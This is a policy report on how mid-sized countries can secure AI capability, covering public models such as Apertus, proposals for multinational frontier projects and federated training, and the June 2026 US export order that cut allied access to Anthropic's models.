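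In Switzerland, the telecommunications company Swisscom was among the first to offer Apertus on its own servers (Swisscom, 2025), and CSCS now runs an inference service for Swiss academics. Users of Lumo, the AI assistant from the encrypted-email company Proton, can choose to share feedback with the Apertus researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This could give Apertus some of the user data that open models usually lack, depending on how many people volunteer.

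### Who uses them

*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Its downloads averaged around 330,000 a month, compared with about 6 million for Meta's small Llama model in January 2026, so Apertus has found an audience but not a mass market. Individual uses of the model are better evidence of its value than download counts.

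The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version of Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own systems. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses the model to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Its journalists can trace how a politician's position has changed and look for contradictions. Researchers at EPFL made Apertus one of the foundations of MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical models. All three users need privacy or transparency more than the best mathematics score.

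South Korean developers have better access to consumers. SK Telecom has deployed its model in large commercial services, and Upstage is working with the web portal Daum. Upstage also plans to add more Asian languages (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). But foreign services still dominate. About 91% of South Koreans who used an AI app in October 2026 used ChatGPT, and Claude's app grew from 140,000 to 2.1 million users in a year. The contest has increased the number of South Korean companies that can build large models, but so far it has done little to change which models people choose.

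### Why not adapt a Chinese model?

The strongest case against training a public model from scratch is that Chinese companies already give away better ones. A government could download one and continue its training on local text. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion new tokens would take 1/150 of the computation used for Apertus, or about 40,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $100,000 at the same rental rate. The government could spend the rest of its money on data, testing and inference.

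Supporters of public models can answer that Apertus's training data is known. Researchers can check whether a medical model has seen the questions in its exam, or look for the source of a strange answer. When a company releases only a model's weights, they have to guess. China also requires public AI services to follow official political values. Someone who adapts a Chinese model can train away the biases they find, but can't be sure they have found them all. This is a good reason for a newspaper or a court to prefer Apertus, though it matters much less to a company that wants to sort invoices.

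Knowing what a model was trained on also makes its legal position clearer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content, and the Swiss team designed its data rules with the Act in mind. Apertus and many Qwen models have the same permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but a licence for the weights doesn't settle whether the developer had the right to use the books and articles in the training data. Apertus reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the team honoured opt-outs rather than seeking permission, and no court has approved its method.

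Apertus's Romansh results show that a public team can serve speakers whom companies overlook, but this is only a limited reason to train a model from scratch. Much of the benefit probably comes from the data and from the people who check the translations, and Lia Rumantscha's work could improve an adapted Qwen as well. SEA-LION takes this approach of adapting existing models. For a language community with little money, collecting good text and adapting the best available model is very likely a better choice than training a new one.

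Building skills is a more persuasive reason. A core team of 17 people trained Apertus with help from many others. They fixed a fault in the chips' driver software, worked around memory problems and learned which methods fail at scale. People who only adapt finished models get much less of this experience. If Chinese companies stopped releasing new weights, Switzerland would have a team that could train a successor. In South Korea, an industry official told Nam that the contest had expanded the talent pool, though he worried about the reputations of the companies that lost.

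Building skills doesn't require a model that beats everyone else's, so it can justify a $15–22 million training run much more easily than a programme that costs billions. Switzerland can regard Apertus as a success if it keeps Swiss researchers in practice and gives public offices a model they can inspect. South Korea's frontier programme has the harder goal of matching the Chinese open models on performance. If it falls short, companies can download those models for free instead.

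## Pooling several countries' resources to build frontier models

South Korea plans to spend $3.5 billion of public money on one frontier programme. If ten countries each contributed a fifth of that sum, they would have twice as much to spend. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The partners could share the cost of training, and each could then run the finished model at home.

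People often call a multinational project to build frontier models a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor all had fixed costs too high for any university and even for some countries, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the label covers plans with very different aims. Some would create a competitor to the American and Chinese developers. Others would give American allies a place in a project led by the United States, and still others would replace all rival projects with a single one.

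### Six designs

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson et al., 2025), a brief by people associated with the Public AI Network, proposes that middle powers form a Public AI Company. Each country would choose at least one national member, either a company such as France's Mistral or a public lab such as Japan's RIKEN. The members would share chips and staff, work together on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, and sell access through a single interface. Each member would adapt the model to local languages and run it in domestic data centres, much as national airlines buy and fly Airbus planes.

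Abecassis and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed a looser partnership in their November 2025 Blueprint. Researchers would work together at a few core sites, and not every member state would host one. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and some countries could join only as research partners.

Project Tapestry, by contrast, is already training small models. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs it with universities, companies and research groups. BharatGen, a public model-building programme, agreed in June 2026 to lead India's participation. Partners train a shared model on their own computers without handing over their data.

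The coalition that Brookings proposed in September 2026 would begin with Europe, Japan and South Korea. It would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other systems where buyers care which country's law governs the operator. Its members would adapt American or Chinese open models where that was safe and cheap, so they would not need to build a general-purpose model for every task.

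In the two remaining designs, the United States would be the most powerful member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get different levels of access.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further by proposing that members ban frontier training outside a single joint project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress.

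| Design | Members | Money | Ownership | Release of models | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus for AI | Ten named middle powers and others, starting with a few labs | Public investment and purchase commitments | A consortium of national companies and labs | Access through one interface; no decision on open weights | No rule yet |
| The Blueprint | Countries with substantial AI resources outside the US and China | Cash, chips, data or staff from members | Members share rights, possibly in proportion to contributions | Founders decide; the Blueprint assumes licences | Governments oversee independent managers; no voting rule |
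| Project Tapestry | Research groups, universities and companies | Sponsors and partners' own computers | Shared base model; partners own their adaptations | Open base model | Rules in development |
| Brookings coalition | Europe, Japan and South Korea first | Several hundred billion dollars from public and private sources | Rights depend on contributions | Access for contributors | Supermajority for major allocations |
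| US-led partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Governments and private investors | Public-private partnership | Central access, or weights under licence | The US decides after consulting allies |
| Single project | Nine founding countries; others may join | Members buy shares | US 52%, other founders 15%, the rest for other countries and investors | Restricted access; releasing weights needs a special majority | Simple majority, with a higher bar for major decisions |

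The voting rules matter most in the single project. Its nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or setting the values a model should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision alone, as could any four founders together.

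Allies would have less control in Belfield's partnership, where they could object or leave but the US government would probably keep the final say. Brookings wants decisions in its proposed coalition to require a supermajority, so that no member can dominate the coalition or hold up the others.

Release policy determines who benefits outside the membership. If the Blueprint's members license their model, a French hospital would have guaranteed access while a clinic in Nairobi might have to buy it. Publishing the weights would help the clinic, but it would also let anyone remove the model's safeguards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies the same conflict between spreading AI's benefits and controlling dangerous systems. Abecassis and colleagues leave the decision to the founding members, who would probably find it one of the hardest parts of the negotiation.

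### How Project Tapestry trains across borders

Tapestry uses federated training, which lets partners train a shared model without moving their data. Each partner, or node, receives a copy of the model, continues training it on local data, and sends back the changes to the weights. The project's central team reviews and combines these changes, then distributes the improved model for the next round of training.

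In the simplest version, the team averages the changes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, training in India raises it to 0.54, and training in Australia lowers it to 0.48. The new shared value is 0.51. A real system repeats this for billions of weights and has to give some contributions more influence than others.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes several ways to contribute data. A partner can publish it, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep it on local machines, or use it only in a private version of the model. The private versions are meant to protect partners from losing access if the consortium changes its strategy. Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, who helped organise the May 2026 workshop in Paris, wants the technical design to guarantee this protection so that partners don't have to rely on a contract. At the workshop, the organisers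 also discussed recording every contribution so that they could remove a bad one later.

The first experiments, which the project calls Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models while exchanging only weights. The results, in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, were mixed:

- With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse.
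- The Indian site had more computing and network capacity, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Australia.
- Training at each site continued when the other site lost its connection.
- Training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The first two results would matter more with larger models. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, and sending it once over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost half an hour. Frequent merging improves the model but slows training, unless engineers find ways to send less data. Countries with very different amounts of hardware may also learn little from one another, although a main purpose of the project is to include countries with less hardware.

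The fourth result should concern any government that wants a joint model to reflect its culture, because a model can choose the expected answers on a questionnaire and still give a user in Delhi much the same advice as before.

Milestone Zero shows that institutions in different countries can train a model together without moving their data, but only at a small scale. According to Tapestry's technical site, the project may start with an existing open-weight model and build its own once it has enough chips, data and experience. It planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt could follow from summer 2027 if the project finds the money and chips.

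### Enough chips for one run

Abecassis and colleagues base their case for feasibility on chips, researchers and data that middle powers already have or are planning to acquire. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer gives an idea of what one public machine could do. Suppose each of its 24,000 chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity:

24,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 9.6 × 10^18 operations a second

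10^26 ÷ (9.6 × 10^18) ≈ 10.4 million seconds, or about 120 days

A partnership with sole use of the machine could therefore complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months, or about six with the Apertus team's allowance for breakdowns. That number of operations is Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models.

A lasting programme also needs computing power to run experiments, improve the model later and serve users. If the experiments took three times as much computing as the final run, the whole cycle would occupy Jupiter for about 480 days, even without breakdowns. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about ten days. By the time the partnership finished one model, a leading company could have tried dozens of ideas that the partnership had no time to test.

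The programme would also need new computing hardware. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries sharing the 2028 cluster equally would pay about $2.1 billion each. That is less than South Korea plans to spend on its own programme, so a group of rich countries could afford it. But they would have to keep paying, because each figure covers only one cluster and a leading lab may build several in a year. Salaries and electricity would cost extra.

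In the Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues expected Europe's public computing capacity to include France's Alice Recoque supercomputer in 2026 and five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but both dates have slipped. A partnership could rent chips in the meantime, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that long-term renting would recreate the dependence the partnership is supposed to end.

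### Researchers and data

The Blueprint counts 87 leading researchers with ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that number includes emigrants. An Indian-born researcher who has spent 20 years at Stanford is counted the same as a British researcher in London, so the figure doesn't show how many would move.

Citations are also a better guide to a researcher's past influence than to the ability to run a training cluster today.

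Abecassis and colleagues propose offering researchers good salaries, large computers, and work on responsible AI under public control. In their view, many researchers dislike how secretive and unaccountable the leading companies are, so the offer would probably attract some of them. A partnership might not need thousands of researchers at first, since Apertus had a core team of 17. It would still have to compete with companies that offer enormous pay and more chips, and promising a public mission would do little to attract researchers until the partnership had the chips it needed.

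Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the text used to train frontier models is already public. The expensive part is having experts write, check and label examples, for instance by marking the errors in a medical diagnosis. Partners could pay for this work once and share the results. They could also add government records and data from their industries.

Such data may become more valuable as public text runs out. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* cites a projection that developers could exhaust the world's public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. This total is 20 times what Apertus used. Factories, hospitals and archives hold much more, but their owners may refuse access for legal or commercial reasons. A new partnership would also lack the user records that OpenAI collects. It is therefore more likely to have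 a data advantage in industrial and scientific models than in a general chatbot.

### Why Airbus delivered and Gaia-X did not

In the late 1960s, European aircraft makers were too small and divided to compete with the American companies Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, later joined by the UK and Spain, created Airbus. France handled avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, the UK the wings and Spain the tail. Their first aircraft, the A300, broke into the market, and Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer, according to Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025).

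Gaia-X was a more recent European attempt to compete with American technology companies. Its members wanted to connect European data and cloud services through common standards. They held years of meetings and ran pilot projects but never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies.

Brookings attributes the difference to how the two projects were organised. Airbus had a company with its own balance sheet, a duty to deliver aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X was an association that wrote standards. It had little capital and no product for which any one member was responsible, and no customer was waiting if a standard came late. This explanation is persuasive, but two cases can't show which feature mattered most.

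The Airbus comparison has limits, as Tan and colleagues explain in an appendix. Airliners had few buyers, many of them national airlines that governments could influence, whereas AI has hundreds of millions of users and many business customers. Boeing's 747 programme cost the equivalent of $10–20 billion today, about as much as the projected 2028 cluster, but an airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model loses its lead within months. Nobody in 1965 could copy a Boeing 707, but open weights let a new AI company start from a model that someone else has published. Its customers can use published models too, which makes it harder to recover the cost of training a new one.

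CERN is good evidence that countries can jointly fund expensive scientific equipment for decades. As particle accelerators grew, they became too costly for universities and then for small countries. CERN's members contributed in proportion to their means and shared the results. A project to give academics computing time, or to study how to make AI systems safe, could work in much the same way.

CERN is a much less useful guide to building a competitor to ChatGPT, because it doesn't have to win customers or release a better product every few months. It also has few military secrets to protect, which is why geopolitical rivals can take part in such projects. Belfield considers this difference a serious flaw in the comparison, because frontier AI has obvious military uses and governments will worry about theft.

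Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests another precedent: Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat is closer to AI than CERN is because it ran a commercial service with strategic importance, but Forethought doesn't claim that it is clearly a better model.

### Governments as customers

Binding orders like those Airbus received could help fund AI, so developers wouldn't have to rely only on grants. For example, hospitals in several countries could sign contracts to buy a diagnostic system once it passes agreed tests. The developer could use the contracts to borrow from a bank against the expected income and build the system. The hospitals' use of the system would then produce data for improving it.

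Brookings estimates that public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Half a percent of that would equal the €10 billion public funding target for the gigafactories. Much of this money is already in public budgets, so governments could redirect some of it without new taxes or EU borrowing. Brookings wants them to commit a fixed share of purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics. Japanese and South Korean suppliers could compete for European contracts, and European suppliers could compete for contracts in Japan and South Korea.

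The European Commission took a small step in this direction on 3 June 2026, when it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would have public bodies consider criteria other than price when buying innovative cloud and AI systems. But the Act is not yet law, and Brookings doubts that its wording would change many purchases. A buyer could weigh a supplier's independence from foreign governments and still choose Microsoft, whereas a binding commitment would guarantee the new supplier some income.

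International trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, but they contain national security exceptions, which Brookings wants governments to use. Governments could more easily defend a requirement that a power grid's control system keep working if access to foreign technology is cut off than a rule that simply excludes American companies.

Tan and colleagues are less confident about steering demand. They support advance purchase commitments, but think AI policy will have to rely mostly on funding chips, staff and models because AI's customers are so scattered. Both views can be right, since governments have little control over which chatbot people use at home but decide which AI systems are used in public hospitals and on many railways. Purchase commitments therefore suit Brookings' industrial coalition better than a general-purpose developer.

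The main danger is that public services get stuck with a poor product. A hospital that must use the joint system for ten years could make worse diagnoses than one that bought from an American company. Governments could reduce this risk by paying only for systems that pass regular tests against the alternatives, though banks will lend less against a contract that the customer can cancel.

### Speed and national rivalry

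Leading companies release new models every few months, and multinational projects have a reputation for being slow. Disagreements over money delayed both the ITER fusion project and Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Abecassis and colleagues propose that governments set the goals and appointed managers make the daily decisions. Tan and colleagues propose starting with a few labs and adding others later. They think ten people could produce a first product in three months, using existing open models and around $150,000 worth of computing (about 100,000 chip-hours).

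Such a pilot would cheaply test whether national labs can work together. But it would use only about a sixtieth of the chip-hours in the main Apertus run, so it would reveal little about whether they can reach the frontier. Independent managers could speed up technical decisions, but they could not approve a new $10 billion cluster, and parliaments would have to find that money every year or two.

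Governments also want the jobs, computing centres and contracts for themselves. In a partnership with only a few core sites, most members would pay for buildings in another country. Japan and South Korea also have unresolved disputes about trust and technology transfer. Tan and colleagues want to avoid permanent national quotas, and Brookings would tie each member's access to its continuing contributions. Airbus reduced the competition for jobs and contracts by giving each country part of the aircraft to build. An AI partnership could similarly have one member run the training cluster while others specialise in data, testing or adapting the model. That would work as long as managers could reassign tasks that a country did badly.

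### Sharing secrets

A joint frontier developer would own methods and weights that rivals want to steal, and each new partner would add people and buildings to protect. In 2024, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, according to Belfield. Protection against a determined government requires the fourth or fifth. At those levels, staff might need security clearances and permission to travel, and might work in windowless rooms without their phones. Many researchers would find this unattractive, so strict security could undermine the partnership's plan to recruit worldwide.

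Belfield replies that the United States already shares military intelligence and technology with its allies. In his version, the computers would be in the United States and American security agencies would protect them. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. That would also stop the United States from taking over the finished model, but Forethought is unsure whether splitting the weights this way is technically possible.

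Middle powers could avoid much of this by publishing their weights, as the Apertus team did. They would then only have to protect private data and unpublished methods. This is sensible for models that pose little danger, but not if the partnership catches up with systems that can help attack computer networks, because a public release would give that help to everyone.

### How Washington might respond

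The US government might see a successful partnership as a threat to American companies. Brookings expects that, besides setting conditions on chip licences, it might apply pressure through tariffs and security relationships. There are already signs of such pressure. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In a draft letter that Reuters reported in August 2026, the State Department warned that countries can't combine participation in Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

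Brookings advises members to cooperate with Pax Silica where their interests overlap and to present their own project as making supply chains more reliable. Belfield, writing two years earlier, thought the chip industry's reliance on allied suppliers gave American allies considerable bargaining power. But East Asian countries also depend on the United States for defence, which makes a threat to withhold supplies hard to believe. He regarded a project without the United States as the allies' second choice.

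A credible plan could still give countries bargaining power before anyone carries it out. Forethought suggests that US allies could threaten to create an "Airbus for AGI" to win a better place in an American-led project. The threat would be more convincing if they had already agreed on a budget and ordered chips. But most of those chips would come from American companies, so the US government would have an early chance to object.

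### Catching a moving frontier

By the time a partnership trains a model as good as today's best, the leading companies will have better ones. Abecassis and colleagues answer that a public project need not copy the companies' approach. It could take risks on new methods and concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and governments may value more than a slightly higher test score. They also think the project would leave behind trained staff, datasets and infrastructure even if it failed to reach the frontier.

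Those by-products are real, but Abecassis and colleagues concede that only models close to the frontier would make members much less dependent on foreign AI. Leading companies also work on reliability and new methods, and they have far more chips for testing them. A partnership that spends its first several billion dollars before it has a distinctive idea will probably produce a decent open model like those Chinese companies already release for free.

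Tan and colleagues would delay training, the most expensive step. Their proposed company would first attract users to existing open models and collect data from that use, then train its own model later. This lowers the risk but leaves members dependent on other developers for longer. Brookings would avoid competing directly with the best chatbots by focusing on industries where control and reliability matter most. However, China is already strong in industrial robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024. Brookings would build its coalition around Noetra, a Japanese project whose robotics model isn't planned until around the 2030 financial year.

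### What has money behind it

Of the six designs, only Tapestry had begun training models by autumn 2026. Under its public roadmap, larger training runs depend on further funding. The AI Alliance was still working out the project's legal form and governance when it published the workshop report. In October it announced expanded work with Vietnam and India.

Public AI wrote in September 2025 that it was "actively incubating" the Airbus idea, but named no budget. The Blueprint, the US-led partnership and the single international project were all proposals without committed funds when published.

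Brookings' proposed coalition would need several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings estimates that the most plausible European and national sources could supply only tens of billions. The total is so high because it covers power supplies, chip production and adapting factories as well as models. Brookings suggests that the EU could issue a special bond to cover part of the gap. Every member state would have to agree to any new EU revenue to repay the bond, and opponents would probably challenge the borrowing in court.

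Governments have so far put much more money into national projects and shared computing than into a joint frontier developer. South Korea's frontier programme and Noetra each serve one country, and the gigafactories will sell computing time to many customers. OpenEuroLLM uses public money to train models across borders, but its budget is less than 1% of what a leading cluster was projected to cost in 2026. Smaller collaborations are testing some of the necessary methods. France's supercomputing agency, GENCI, is working with the University of Bristol on training across separate computing centres. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centres from several countries, including the United States, to build large scientific models.

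## Securing access to frontier models built abroad

A country that needs a frontier model this year has to use an American or Chinese one, because the proposed joint projects have little funding. Many governments therefore focus on keeping their access to foreign models. In June 2026, the United States cut allied governments off from two of the best models for 18 days, and they learned how little protection they had.

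### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview version to about 50 organisations. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, would get access once they met its security requirements. Many of them ran or supplied power, water, health and communications systems. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying press reports, lists Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

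On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as the newer Mythos 5, with more safeguards. For example, it passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. It believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique demonstrated and said it had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

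On 26 June, the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. About 100 organisations, all American, regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group, 20 according to The Stack, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this limit, while Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release. A company can normally refuse a request, but two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to comply.

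On 30 June, the department lifted its controls on Anthropic, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The government later removed the restriction on OpenAI too.

Hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a British member of parliament. Few users can have come to depend on it, because it had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to protect critical systems probably lost more, since the US government restored access for American ones first. The cut-off could also disrupt companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to find every internal tool that used either model and switch it to another.

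### The legal basis

Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

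Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that these powers cover the use of a chatbot. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

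The government could reply that access lets rivals distil the model from its answers. The essay's counterexample is compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort, but which the rule on releases inside the United States does not cover. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

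Allied governments had no obvious point at which to object. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau can send an "is informed" letter without their approval, so a foreign minister who called the State Department would not have reached anyone whose consent was needed.

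### How governments responded

The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as calling Europe "a trusted partner".

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. AI company heads joined a G7 working session for the first time (G7 Research Group, 2026). President Macron expected progress in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*), but the leaders pledged only closer coordination. The meaning of "partner" was still open, and a source told The Nightly that it could mean either countries or companies (*Donald Trump and G7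 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*).

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act shortly before the cut-off. The act would sort cloud and AI systems into four levels of sovereignty so that no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. But only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Nolan also quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

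A US executive order signed in June set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials then jointly choose trusted partners to receive early access. Kessler told Congress that companies that don't take part know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". The system is therefore only weakly voluntary, and other countries have no formal role in it.

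### Carnegie's four scenarios

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, set out a framework for choosing a strategy based on the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

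In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the gap between leaders and followers is large. One or a few companies build systems that others can't copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. As models gain stronger military and hacking abilities, American security agencies press for tighter limits on who can use them. Allied government agencies might still get access, but the public mostly would not. The best strategy for some countries is to control something the American AI industry needs, so that cutting them off would also hurt the United States.

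Priorities differ in the other three combinations. If progress is fast but cheap models stay close to the best ones, almost everyone can get good AI, and the gains go to countries that quickly reorganise their hospitals, factories and offices. If progress is slow and the gap is large, access is still worth bargaining for, but governments have more time to negotiate and develop alternatives. If progress is slow and the gap is small, a government can buy whatever is cheapest and spend its money on training people to use it.

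The Carnegie researchers acknowledge that the variables are linked, since progress that requires huge amounts of compute tends to favour the leader. Because the gap matters more for some tasks than others, a government may need a different strategy for each task.

Controlling a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost all of these futures, according to the framework, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, the researchers advise governments to keep their options open and guard against the most dangerous outcomes. But they warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large early bet that paid off.

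### Data centres in return for access

A month before the order, Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that security fears, American political pressure and a shortage of chips would soon limit access to frontier AI. Software companies can serve an extra country at almost no cost, so a large market has bargaining power. AI companies are less eager for new customers because each one uses scarce chips.

Leicht therefore proposes that countries offer what AI companies lack. A government would provide cheap or guaranteed electricity for an American company's data centre, and the company would commit by contract to always supply the country with its best models. If the company broke this commitment, the government could cut off the electricity. If the US government tried to restrict access, American companies would lobby against the restrictions to protect their investments.

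Cutting the power to a one-gigawatt data centre would cost its owner roughly $21 million a day. This assumes the site cost about $38 billion to build, as Epoch AI estimates, and that the owner spreads the cost over five years. An 18-day shutdown would cost about $375 million. That is enough to make the owner complain to Washington, but it is small compared with the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. A country would therefore need several such sites to have much influence. A shutdown would also hurt local customers who rely on the data centre for other services.

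A contract can't override an export order. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it within hours. At best, countries could negotiate compensation, advance notice and a guaranteed switch to another model. These terms would help a hospital, for example, but they wouldn't keep the frontier model running.

Local hosting gives more protection if the model's weights are stored in the country and the operator can run them without the developer's permission. The model could then keep working if access were cut off, although it would stop improving. But giving weights to a foreign operator is probably an export under American law, according to the Harvard Law Review, so the US government has clearer authority to block the transfer in advance. Developers also worry that the weights could be stolen, and Leicht advises countries that want to host models to improve the security of their data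 centres first.

### Bargaining with the supply chain

Several middle powers make things that the American AI industry can't easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and materials used to make chips. These countries could in theory slow American AI if Washington cut off their access to models.

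The main difficulty is timing. Anthropic switched its models off on the day it received the order, but halting sales of lithography machines would mostly reduce chip production a year or more later. Halting memory shipments would hurt sooner, because chip makers need memory to finish every AI processor. Supply-chain power is therefore more useful for discouraging a long cut-off than for ending a short one.

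A government that used this power would also harm its own companies, which would lose their largest customers. ASML relies on American parts, including light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate by withholding parts for the same machines.

Countries without a place in the chip industry could focus on a sector that AI progress depends on to have effects in the real world, as Leicht recommends in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*. For example, an AI model may suggest a new drug, but someone still has to run the clinical trials and manufacture it. A country that does this quickly and well becomes a valuable partner. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four routes to more control over AI.

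Specialisation takes years, and a country can lose its position if a foreign buyer takes over the leading company. Not every country can specialise, either. Forethought suggests that allies use America's need for help in competing with China as leverage, but asks what the UK could realistically do if the United States refused it access. A poorer country with few chip suppliers or advanced factories would have even less to offer.

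### Open models as a fallback

An open-weight model that a government has already downloaded will keep working whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Downloading one is the cheapest protection against a cut-off, and such models can handle most everyday work. Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences* quotes an opinion piece by Mozilla's chief technology officer, who thinks needing a supplier's permission is acceptable for frontier AI but not for everyday AI, which he regards as critical infrastructure.

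The fallback is least useful in cybersecurity, where even a few months' delay can be critical. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If that forecast is right, a country cut off from Mythos could eventually use a similar model, but so could its attackers. Until then, attackers who had obtained a better model than the country had would have the advantage.

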